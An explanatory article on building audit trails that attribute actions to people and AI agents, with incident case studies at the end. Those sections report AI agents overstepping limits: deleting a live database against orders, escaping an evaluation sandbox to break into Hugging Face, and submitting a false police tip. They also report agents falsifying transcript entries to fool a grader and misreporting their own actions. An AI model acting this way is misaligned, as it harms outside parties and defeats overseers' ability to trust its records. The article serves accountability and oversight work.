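# Unified audit trails for human and AI actions

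## What is an audit trail, and who acts in it?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that an organisation keeps so that someone can later reconstruct actions, check them against rules and attribute them to whoever took them. The *audit trail* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms says the record must hold enough for someone to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result. Another definition in the same entry, from 2015, asks only for a record of who accessed a system and what operations "the user" performed. That wording suits a person working at a keyboard better than a user who has handed the job to an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, includes attempted accesses as well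 as completed ones, so a request that the system refused belongs in the trail too.

### A refund at a bank

In a hypothetical case, a bank customer complains about a $35 fee, and a customer service employee asks an AI agent to refund it. The agent looks up the account and has a second agent check whether the bank's policy allows the refund. The second agent reports that it does. The first agent prepares the payment, another employee approves it on screen, and the payment system sends the customer $35. Some weeks later, an internal auditor picks out the payment and asks how it came about.

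Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, hold that a defensible audit has to answer five questions. For the refund they come out roughly like this:

- What happened? The auditor wants the account that the agents looked up, the amount that the first agent entered and the amount that the payment system sent.
- In what context? Perhaps the bank's software refused a first attempt, and the agent tried again with a different reason before the second employee saw anything.
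- Was it allowed? The bank may cap the refunds that an agent can prepare, or forbid an employee to approve a colleague's request above some sum.
- Who was responsible? Candidates include the employee who asked, the employee who approved and the team that set up the agents.
- Can the record be trusted? Someone with access to it may have changed it since.

### Logs, traces and audits

Most software already produces records that incidentally answer some of these questions. An application log is a stream of messages that a program writes for the people who maintain it, such as start-ups, errors and slow responses. NIST's *audit log* entry describes something closer to an audit trail, a chronological record of accesses and operations over a given period, but it doesn't include the sufficiency test. A log can list operations accurately and still omit a link that a reconstruction needs, such as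 which request led to which payment.

A trace is a technical record of which software step caused which, and engineers keep it mainly for debugging. A trace of the refund would show that the first agent's message triggered the second agent's policy check, and how long each took. It would not normally show why the second employee had the authority to approve the refund. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the word more broadly, to cover all of an agent's inputs, reasoning, calls and observations during a run, and they treat the trace as the main material for reconstructing what happened. A trace of that kind can supply part of an audit trail, but approvals and grants of authority still have to come from other sources.

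The same omission turns up in the records that developers keep of training runs and software versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) observes that these often leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why. In one of its scenarios, a customer follows guidance from a bank's mortgage chatbot, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended product unsuitable. To work out what went wrong, the bank has to know which version of the model was answering customers at the time, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. Nian and colleagues point out that this sort of trail covers a model's life from training to deployment, but not the tool calls and hand-offs of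 an agent at work. The refund auditor needs to know both what the agents did and which versions of them were running.

An audit is an examination that uses the trail as evidence. Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability means that the system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for auditing to succeed. Accountability is the goal, which they define as the ability to determine whether the system complied and who is responsible if it did not. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

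Auditability does not guarantee accountability, which Ojewale and colleagues say also requires identifiable actors, a body that can question them, and the possibility of consequences. By that standard, a bank with a flawless record of the refund is auditable but not accountable if it's nobody's job to read the record.

### The actors

The two employees are easy to identify because each logs in under a personal account that the bank can match to a person. The payment system probably runs under a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than to a named person. Strictly, a service account is a name in the record, not an actor. Several programs can share one, and then an entry under it shows only that something with the right password acted, not which program it was.

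The actor behind a service account is often fixed automation, software whose steps a programmer set in advance. One example is a script that sends out approved refunds at two every night. Another is robotic process automation, in which a bot follows rules to work through screens as a clerk would. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places such bots near one end of a continuum based on how much of a task the software decides at run time and how much its designers decided beforehand.

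Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it runs in a loop: a language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, the model takes in the result, and the cycle repeats. They use "planning" to mean output that would count as planning if a person produced it, without implying human-like understanding or intent. The boundary is less clear in real deployments. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* reports that most of the enterprise systems observed were workflows with agentic steps, meaning that a programmer fixes the order of the stages and the model fills in some of them. A bank could build its refund process this way, with lookup, policy check, approval and payment always in that order. An auditor would then need to know which parts the programmer had fixed and which the model had decided when the process ran.

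A sub-agent is an agent that another agent sets to work on part of a task, such as the policy check in the refund. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies from four other countries, notes that some systems create sub-agents on their own and that operators cannot always see the resulting chains. A bank may also run forty copies of its refund agent at once. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy, or instance, as a distinct entity because each has its own context, so a record that says "the refund agent did it" identifies the product but not the instance that acted. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, also separates the agent that selected an action from the agent that issued the command. If a workflow records only that "the agent decided", a reader cannot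 tell whether the decision was delegated or autonomous.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an actor acts. For the refund, the principals are the employee who made the request and the bank, on whose authority the employee acts. Security engineers also use the word for any identity that a system can authenticate. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance is for developers to construct each agent as a "distinct principal", whereas in the glossary of Reid and colleagues a principal is always a human or an organisation.

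A delegation is a grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes delegation, which gives an agent a right to act for a limited time, from ownership, which ties the agent to the human responsible for it. For example, the head of the team that runs the refund agent might own it, while the employee who typed the request delegated this particular job. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) stresses in its definition that a delegation need not correspond to a single run of the software. If an employee authorises an agent to deal with fee complaints for a week, fifty refunds may fall under one delegation.

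### How an agent differs from a scheduled script

A script and an AI agent can both send refunds automatically. Someone can find out what the script did by reading its code and running it again on the same data. An agent's code and instructions are not enough to show what it did, because it chooses its steps as it goes, may choose different ones next time, and can hand part of the work to another agent.

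*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much the steps vary by giving six models, all now fairly old, the same 19 office tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average. The arguments, the details a model fills in when it calls a tool (such as a search term or a date), scored 0.69, and only 0.52 on vague requests. Most of this variation looked harmless, because differences in arguments did not predict failure, although differences in the choice of tools did.

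Newer models show a similar pattern on financial work. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 compliance and data-operations cases and measured how closely the repeated runs agreed.

| What had to match between repeats | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

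In one case, the decision and the tools were the same in every run, but the history that the tools retrieved varied. The study does not establish that this variation made the decisions worse or riskier. Two other models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, repeated their whole path exactly on a different set of 50 cases, in all the runs the researchers could compare.

Switching off deliberate randomness does not guarantee that an agent will act the same way each time. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-company finances, set models to always pick the most likely next piece of text, and results still differed between runs. The paper attributes this to the shared servers, where the way requests are batched and tiny rounding differences can change a tool call.

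A rerun of the refund would therefore probably reproduce the decision fairly well, but it would be a poor guide to what the agents looked at along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists harder compliance auditing among the problems caused by varying action sequences. An auditor who wants to know which steps the agents actually took needs a record made at the time.

### Hashes, signatures and tamper-evidence

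That record is also data, so a person or an agent could edit it. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Cryptography offers two basic tools against this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing $35 to $350 gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to alter a record and keep the same hash. An auditor who holds last month's hash can hash today's record and compare the two. Whoever edits the record can also recompute the hash, so the auditor's copy must be kept where the editor cannot access it.

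A signer makes a digital signature by combining data with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone or something with the secret key signed exactly these data. It does not show that the data are true, and a thief who copies an agent's key can make signatures that pass the same check.

Neither tool stops anyone from changing or deleting a record. A record is tamper-evident if an examiner can detect later changes, and tamper-proof if nobody can change it at all. Tamper-proofing is hard to achieve when an administrator can wipe a disk, but write-once storage partly achieves it by blocking changes and deletions for a set period. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels. The lowest is no protection. Next come append-only records, whose entries nobody can delete or reorder, and then hash chains, in which each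 record contains the hash of the one before. Signed records rank highest because outsiders can verify them without relying on the system that produced them.

### What "unified" means

The refund leaves entries in at least three places: the platform that runs the agents, the approval screen and the payment system. A unified audit trail can be one database that all three write to, or separate logs that share identifiers so that an investigator can join them. The second kind fits one of the ATIS glossary's definitions of "audit trail", a "logical path linking a sequence of events".

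*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample log entry that shows how entries are linked. Each entry records identifiers for the whole workflow, the current task and the task that called it, along with the identities of the calling and receiving agents. The auditor collects every entry with the refund's workflow identifier, then traces each task back through its callers to the first request.

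Inside one bank, a single database is easier to search. When several companies take part, joined logs are often the only realistic choice because no single organisation controls the full lifecycle, a point Ojewale and colleagues make about language models. Reid and colleagues call the cross-company version federated audit infrastructure, in which each organisation contributes its own segment of the log and the segments together form one tamper-evident trace. The scope of "unified" also varies. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends "unified audit logs" for interactions between agents. Following that recommendation alone would record the hand-off to the second agent but not the employee's approval.

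An auditor can reliably join logs from different systems only if every system passes the identifier on. If the payment system accepts an amount and an account number but drops the workflow number, the auditor has to infer from the time and the amount that a request and a payment belong together.

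## Why do separate records of people and agents leave gaps?

A bank that refunds ten fees a day can usually match each payment to its request by time and amount. If agents help the bank refund ten thousand a day, many of them for $35, several requests will fit the same payment. The auditor then can't tell which request led to which payment, even if every system recorded its own part correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for actions that passed every identity check but that nobody can connect to a task a person authorised. The researchers consider such an action more dangerous than one from an unknown source, because it looks legitimate.

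### Agents that work under a person's login

When an employee logs in, most business software issues a token, a string of characters that accompanies each later request and identifies the user. An agent working for the employee often gets the same kind of token. When the agent presents it to the payment system, the system accepts it as the employee's and logs the action under the employee's name. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that no subsequent log in the chain then shows whether the agent or the employee acted.

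An employee may therefore be blamed for a refund they never requested, and an employee who sent money to a friend can say that the agent did it. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a guide from the login software company Auth0, points out that the person and the agent may use different network addresses or devices, which sometimes helps investigators tell them apart. These differences don't exist when the agent runs on the employee's own laptop.

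*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) attributes the gaps to impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, and recommends credentials that name both the user and the agent so that the receiving system can log both.

### Accounts that several agents or people share

A bank can avoid impersonation by having its agents use a service account, but if several agents share one, the records don't show which of them acted. Reid and colleagues describe two other cases in which an investigator can identify the agent but not the principal. The organisation may never have linked the agent's identity to an accountable person, or the agent may serve many people while its records omit who requested each task. For example, if two hundred staff used a refund agent with its own account, the log would distinguish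 the agent's actions from theirs, but an auditor couldn't tell who had requested a particular refund.

Agents in group chats make this harder, because people with different permissions give instructions in the same conversation. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents that a team shares.

An agent's name in the log can also mislead. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges and approves payments. The log entries carry the name of a trusted agent, so they look normal and the attack takes longer to detect.

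### Approval in one system, payment in another

Suppose the approval screen records that an employee approved request 4471 at 14:02, and the payment system records that a service account sent $35 at 14:03. The two entries don't show whether this was the payment the employee approved. A fault could have changed the amount after the approval, or the software could have paid twice on one approval. Auth0, which sells approval and logging tools, recommends attaching a lasting identifier to the approval request and passing it along until the action is complete. Following this advice doesn't require buying its products.

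The meaning of an approval can also get lost between agents. Surapani and colleagues note that intermediate agents may discard or summarise the task that a person authorised. For example, an employee might approve a refund of the March overdraft fee, but the next agent receives only "refund $35". If the customer paid two $35 overdraft fees, the payment log won't show which one the employee meant.

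When an agent acts on another company's systems, the evidence is split between different organisations. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the affected service can see the harmful actions, the accounts and the network traffic, but cannot tell from them which company's model was running or whose account was behind it. Human attackers are hard to trace for similar reasons. Agents make the problem more urgent because they act quickly across many services, sometimes without anyone intending harm.

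### Different names, clocks and retention periods

The agent platform may list an employee by email address and the payment system by staff number. Someone has to keep a table that matches the two, including for people who have left.

Clocks that disagree cause subtler errors. If the payment system's clock is 90 seconds slow, a payment made a minute after its approval will appear to have been made half a minute before it, and the auditor will see a breach that never happened. If the clock is fast instead, a payment made before its approval could look properly approved.

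Retention periods may also differ. The bank might keep payment records for seven years, approvals for one year and agent logs for thirty days. An auditor who arrives 45 days after the refund can tell that someone approved it and that the bank paid it, but not what the agents did beforehand. Surapani and colleagues say that every intermediate log has to stay available, consistent and searchable for as long as an investigation might need it.

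### Drafts that disappear

Some gaps arise inside a single document, for example when an agent writes a draft, a person edits it, and the system saves only the final version under the person's name.

EFF, a US digital-rights group, found such a gap in Draft One, an Axon product that writes police reports from audio recordings. The officer copied the AI's text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. StateScoop reports that officers had to sign a statement that they had used the tool and checked the text. A court could therefore know that AI had helped, but not whether the officer or the AI had written a disputed sentence. An Axon product manager said the company had intentionally not kept the drafts. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now lists a retention report for original AI-generated drafts, which suggests that at least some police forces can keep them.

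For the refund, the agent might enter "bank error" as the reason and the employee might change it to "goodwill". If the system keeps only the last save, an auditor who suspects that staff are hiding bank errors cannot compare the two entries.

### Why better traces do not solve the problem

In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Abhinav Mishra and Kumar Sharad prove that traces cannot fill these gaps in general, even though they record which step caused which. The paper asks which delegation each logged event belonged to, a narrower question than who was responsible.

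In their example, two delegations to the same agent overlap in time. The agent works in Drive (file storage), Slack (team chat) and Confluence (an internal wiki), and leaves six events in two traces, A and B. The two right-hand columns show two ways to divide the events between the delegations.

| Event | Trace | Split by trace | Another split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 1 |
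| 2. Read messages in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 3. Read another file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |
| 4. Read a page in Confluence | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 2 |
| 5. Post in Slack | B | Delegation 2 | Delegation 1 |
| 6. Write a file in Drive | A | Delegation 1 | Delegation 2 |

The paper's second split, unlike the table's, goes by tool, with everything in Drive under delegation 1 and the rest under delegation 2. But the three Drive events are also the three in trace A, so the two splits are the same for these six events and the example as printed doesn't make its point. The table's last column does make it, with a split in which one person asked the agent to read a file and a chat and post a summary, and another asked it to read a file and a wiki page and write a report. The logs would be identical under either split. In a later five-event example that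 works as intended, grouping by time gives one job, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

The general proof doesn't rely on either example. Call the events *E*, the causal links between them *C*, and their recorded details, such as the user, time and tool, *A*. Let *R* be the true assignment of events to delegations. The logging system observes all of this but writes down only part of it:

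F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A)

Because *F* drops the assignment of events to delegations, any two different assignments produce the same record, and no method that uses only the record can tell which was true. For example, six events can be divided between two delegations in 62 ways if each delegation gets at least one event, and the record is consistent with all of them.

Mishra and Sharad's conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that none of the recorded details encode which delegation an event belonged to. In practice, the details often narrow down the possibilities. If only one open request mentions a customer's account, an auditor can safely guess that this request led to a payment into the account. The proof establishes that no method can always match events to delegations from such records, but not how often a careful investigator would fail.

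### Why a session number is not enough

Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why stamping every event with a session or task number fails to close the gaps, and all three could affect the refund. The second agent may run in separate software that starts its own session, so one delegation ends up under two unrelated numbers. If the policy check times out and the first agent starts again, the retry may get a third number. Finally, a plain number doesn't link a session to its parent, so even an auditor who finds all three sessions can't tell from the numbers that the second agent got its authority from the first.

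Their alternative is a record that meets four requirements:

- Every event carries an identifier for the delegation, which stays the same however many sessions or traces the work takes.
- The record keeps authority apart from causation, because one delegation can cover unconnected traces and one trace can contain work under several delegations.
- Each delegation points to the one it came from, so that a single search also finds the work of sub-agents.
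- Different systems use the same basic words for actions, such as "read", "write" and "share", and describe resources in comparable ways.

Adding a "delegation" field to existing logs would not meet these requirements, particularly if agents could write anything in it. In the proposed design, a gateway, which is a layer of software between the agents and their tools, issues the delegation identifier and ties it to an authenticated person or service. If an action arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it "unbound". Without that mark, an investigator couldn't tell an action that had no delegation from one whose delegation went unrecorded.

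### How badly guesswork performs

Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, then simulated an organisation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three kinds of task 3,000 times each: reading from several tools in parallel and combining the results, dividing work among several agents, and retrying after failures. Between 60% and 80% of the events carried a trace identifier. The researchers compared three ways to guess which events belonged together:

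- Trace only: group events by trace, and fall back on the session or task number where there is no trace.
- Time window: group events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, using whichever window worked best.
- Hybrid: start from traces and sessions, then merge groups that share a time window, user, agent instance and tool. This approximates how security teams work now.

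They measured ambiguity, the number of groupings that fit the record, and recall, the share of a delegation's events that the method found. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

| Task | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Median ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads | Median recall (5th percentile) | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several agents | Median ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
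| Several agents | Median recall (5th percentile) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Median ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries | Median recall (5th percentile) | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These numbers come from the paper's results table. The paper's text contradicts the table on two of them, attributing the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid. Both the text and the table show that grouping by trace performed very poorly on parallel reads and retries. On parallel reads, it gave a single, unambiguous answer that missed 94% of a typical delegation's events, because the median delegation there was spread over 35 causally unconnected pieces.

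The hybrid's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because recall doesn't penalise a method for including events that belong to someone else. A method that put every event in one group would also score 1. The trace-only method did well with several agents because each delegation in the set-up happened to produce one connected trace, which the paper calls a coincidence.

The paper's own method scored 1 on both measures by construction, because the gateway stamps each event with its delegation and the gateway's records also served as the correct answers. The simulation can therefore show how badly the other methods do, but it doesn't independently test the new one. The perfect score also applies only to events that passed through the gateway. The simulation sent only 80% of tool calls through it, with a separate 5% chance that a call would bypass it. The paper describes these settings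 as a stress test, not a picture of typical companies.

### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions

Only 28% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey could reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" across all their environments. The non-profit security organisation collected 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges*, a news report on the same survey, adds that 31% could trace an action back to an agent and another 32% expected to be able to track agent activity within a year.

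Surapani and colleagues cite the 28% figure as the share of organisations that can trace actions to a human sponsor. The survey's wording is broader, and an organisation that can trace an action only to a service account might have answered yes, so the share that can trace actions to a named person may well be lower.

Strata Identity, which sells software for managing human and agent identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It stands to gain if companies believe they have a tracing problem. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, also paid for and helped write a second survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Of its 228 respondents, 68% said their organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. When asked what identities agents use,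 43% reported shared service accounts and 31% said they let agents operate under human identities, though these answers overlap.

Both surveys record what professionals believe about their own organisations, and neither tested those beliefs by having anyone trace an actual action, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But shared accounts and borrowed logins are ordinary set-up choices that IT staff are well placed to know about, so the answers about them suggest that the first two gaps are common.

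### One central store or several linked logs?

An organisation could send every log to one database, and Auth0 recommends streaming its logs to a central analysis platform. This makes the logs easier to search, and an auditor no longer has to ask several teams for their files.

Even if ordinary logs sat side by side in one database, an investigator would still have to do most of the work of matching user names, translating each tool's terms and guessing at time windows. Mishra and Sharad counted the steps of this kind needed to write typical investigative queries. Ordinary logs took between 5 and 14 steps, and logs with delegation identifiers and common terms took between 1 and 3. The counts are their own, but the individual steps are easy to recognise.

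A central store also concentrates sensitive data. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log may contain the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of credentials, which makes it a valuable target. One break-in would expose what an attacker would otherwise have to collect separately from the agent platform, the approval system and the payment system.

The Australian Signals Directorate notes in its guidance that agents' long reasoning and large amounts of context produce very big logs, much of them repetitive or of little use for oversight. Even short entries can require a lot of storage. In Mishra and Sharad's small trial, adding delegation details increased the size of an event from 341 to 588 bytes. At the top of their simulated range, two million delegations a day with 500 events each, events of that size would take up about 590 gigabytes a day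 before compression, not counting prompts or documents.

A central store is also a single point of failure. If it goes down, the bank must either stop paying refunds or pay them without a central record. Separate logs avoid that problem, but any one of them can lose its part of the record. If each of five systems has an independent 95% chance of still holding its part after a year, an auditor has only about a 77% chance of finding all five parts.

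Someone also has to keep the identifiers consistent across separate logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. In the refund, that would be the bank's agent platform team, which may have no authority over an outside payment processor. Companies that don't trust each other can write to a shared ledger that none of them controls, but Surapani and colleagues point out that the entries still have to be matched.

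For a single bank, a central index of identifiers, times and types of action looks better than either merging all the records or keeping them fully separate. The prompts, customer documents and full messages could stay in the systems that produced them. Mishra and Sharad's design would suit this, because it records no prompts or message contents and its gateway can run as several local adapters. The index would still reveal which employee dealt with which customer, so it would need its own protection. The bank would also have to match the retention periods of the index and the source logs, or the index would soon be full of references to logs their owners had already deleted.

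## What have incidents shown about missing records?

When records don't separate two actors, an organisation can blame the wrong one. The British Post Office did this for years with Horizon, the branch accounting system that Fujitsu built and introduced from 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to repay any shortfall that Horizon showed. When they couldn't explain one, the Post Office often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as evidence. Courts convicted more than 900 people in such cases, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

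### Horizon and the support staff

A shortfall could arise because someone in the branch had taken money or made a mistake, because the software had gone wrong, or because someone at Fujitsu had changed the account. The Post Office long maintained that the last was impossible. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court case *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete branch transaction data remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the version of Horizon used until 2010, some of the transactions they inserted would look as if they came from the branch's own counter.

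Fujitsu's logs of its most privileged staff users went back only to October 2009. Until July 2015 they showed when a user had logged on and off, but not what the user did in between. An examiner could therefore establish that someone had been able to change accounts on a given day, but not whether they had. People at Fujitsu had known of the weakness since at least 2002, when a design document described support staff as having unrestricted and unaudited access to every system, including the computers on branch counters. The document came to light through the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams.

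Fujitsu kept a fuller archive of branch transactions, but subpostmasters could not search it. The Post Office had to request extracts from Fujitsu, and it did not always do so before prosecuting. English courts also presumed that computers worked correctly unless someone gave reason to doubt it, so the gaps in the record mostly hurt the defendants.

Almost twenty years passed before a court established what the support staff had been able to do. Much of the evidence came from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, and from internal fault reports. A Fujitsu witness at first disputed Roll's account of remote access but later accepted much of it. The audit trail should have made such testimony unnecessary, but it was too incomplete to confirm or refute Roll's account.

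### Replit and the agent's own account

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent on Replit, a service for writing and running programs. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Lemkin's posts on X, including screenshots of his conversation with the agent. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data, that it had panicked, and that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. He also complained that the agent had invented data and misreported test results.

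The agent's explanation was more text from the same model, and the part that Lemkin could check was wrong, so "I panicked" is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The saved versions of his project were more useful because Replit's platform, not the agent, had made them. An investigator who has only an agent's account of its actions should treat that account as unreliable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases and add a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change anything. Both measures restrict the agent but add little to the record of its actions.

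### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A year later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents in the test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents they were.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's summary of its investigation, which covered about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's own logs were not enough for the investigation, because the agents had worked from a machine that belonged to neither company and had left logs there. Hugging Face retrieved some of those logs while stopping the intrusion and matched them with its own. Because it retrieved only some of them, the 17,600 actions are a minimum. The investigation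 also depended partly on luck, since a reset of that machine a few days earlier could have destroyed the evidence.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents reconstructed the timeline of the incident in hours rather than the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and ran it on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen passwords and keys in the logs to an outside provider. An organisation that plans to read its logs with a hosted model should find out before an incident whether the model will accept them.

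Hugging Face now knew what the intruder had done, but not who was behind it. OpenAI could identify its own agents but did not know that they had been in Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's responders trace unusual network activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that it need not stop |
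| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was involved |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its evaluation |
| 20 July | The two companies match their records |

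The match rested on three details in OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match came seven days after the last recovered action and eleven days after the first. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its models' role the next day.

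OpenAI could have responded sooner with the records it had. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. It also had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it has since improved its monitors with hindsight, so the early July version might have done worse.

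### What OpenAI's transcripts left out

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a very large but incomplete record. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which about 1,200 agents had used.

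The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated the times. Most transcripts were also missing small parts, some of which had disappeared when the agents' virtual machines were reset.

The investigators estimated coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor could use the same method wherever two systems record the same events, but it cannot find actions that both systems missed.

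Some transcript entries were false. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, in which a recorded command or its output did not match what had happened. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The cases they found were small, obvious tests. They did not see any agent succeed in altering earlier entries, but they could not rule out such changes or subtler fakes.

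OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts could be right if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the record. But Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them as evidence, so an outside investigator cannot assume that such transcripts are accurate.

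The investigators used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the material, which produced well over a thousand pages. The analysis contained errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often took the viewpoint of the agents it described. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They still considered AI indispensable, because people could not have covered so much data in the time available.

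The agents' written reasoning did provide evidence about their motives that a log of actions lacked. Hugging Face inferred from the actions it recovered that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who also had the reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it. Many agents already had the answers. The second explanation rests on better evidence, although it depends partly on GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries.

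### Anthropic's unread records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 logged evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, or one for every 47,000 runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The transcripts already contained the evidence, but Anthropic did not find it until this review.

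In October 2026 Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. On 18 July an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police request for information about the case, and Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

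Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. The tip had never reached investigators. It read like a message from a witness, so an officer who had seen it would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it.

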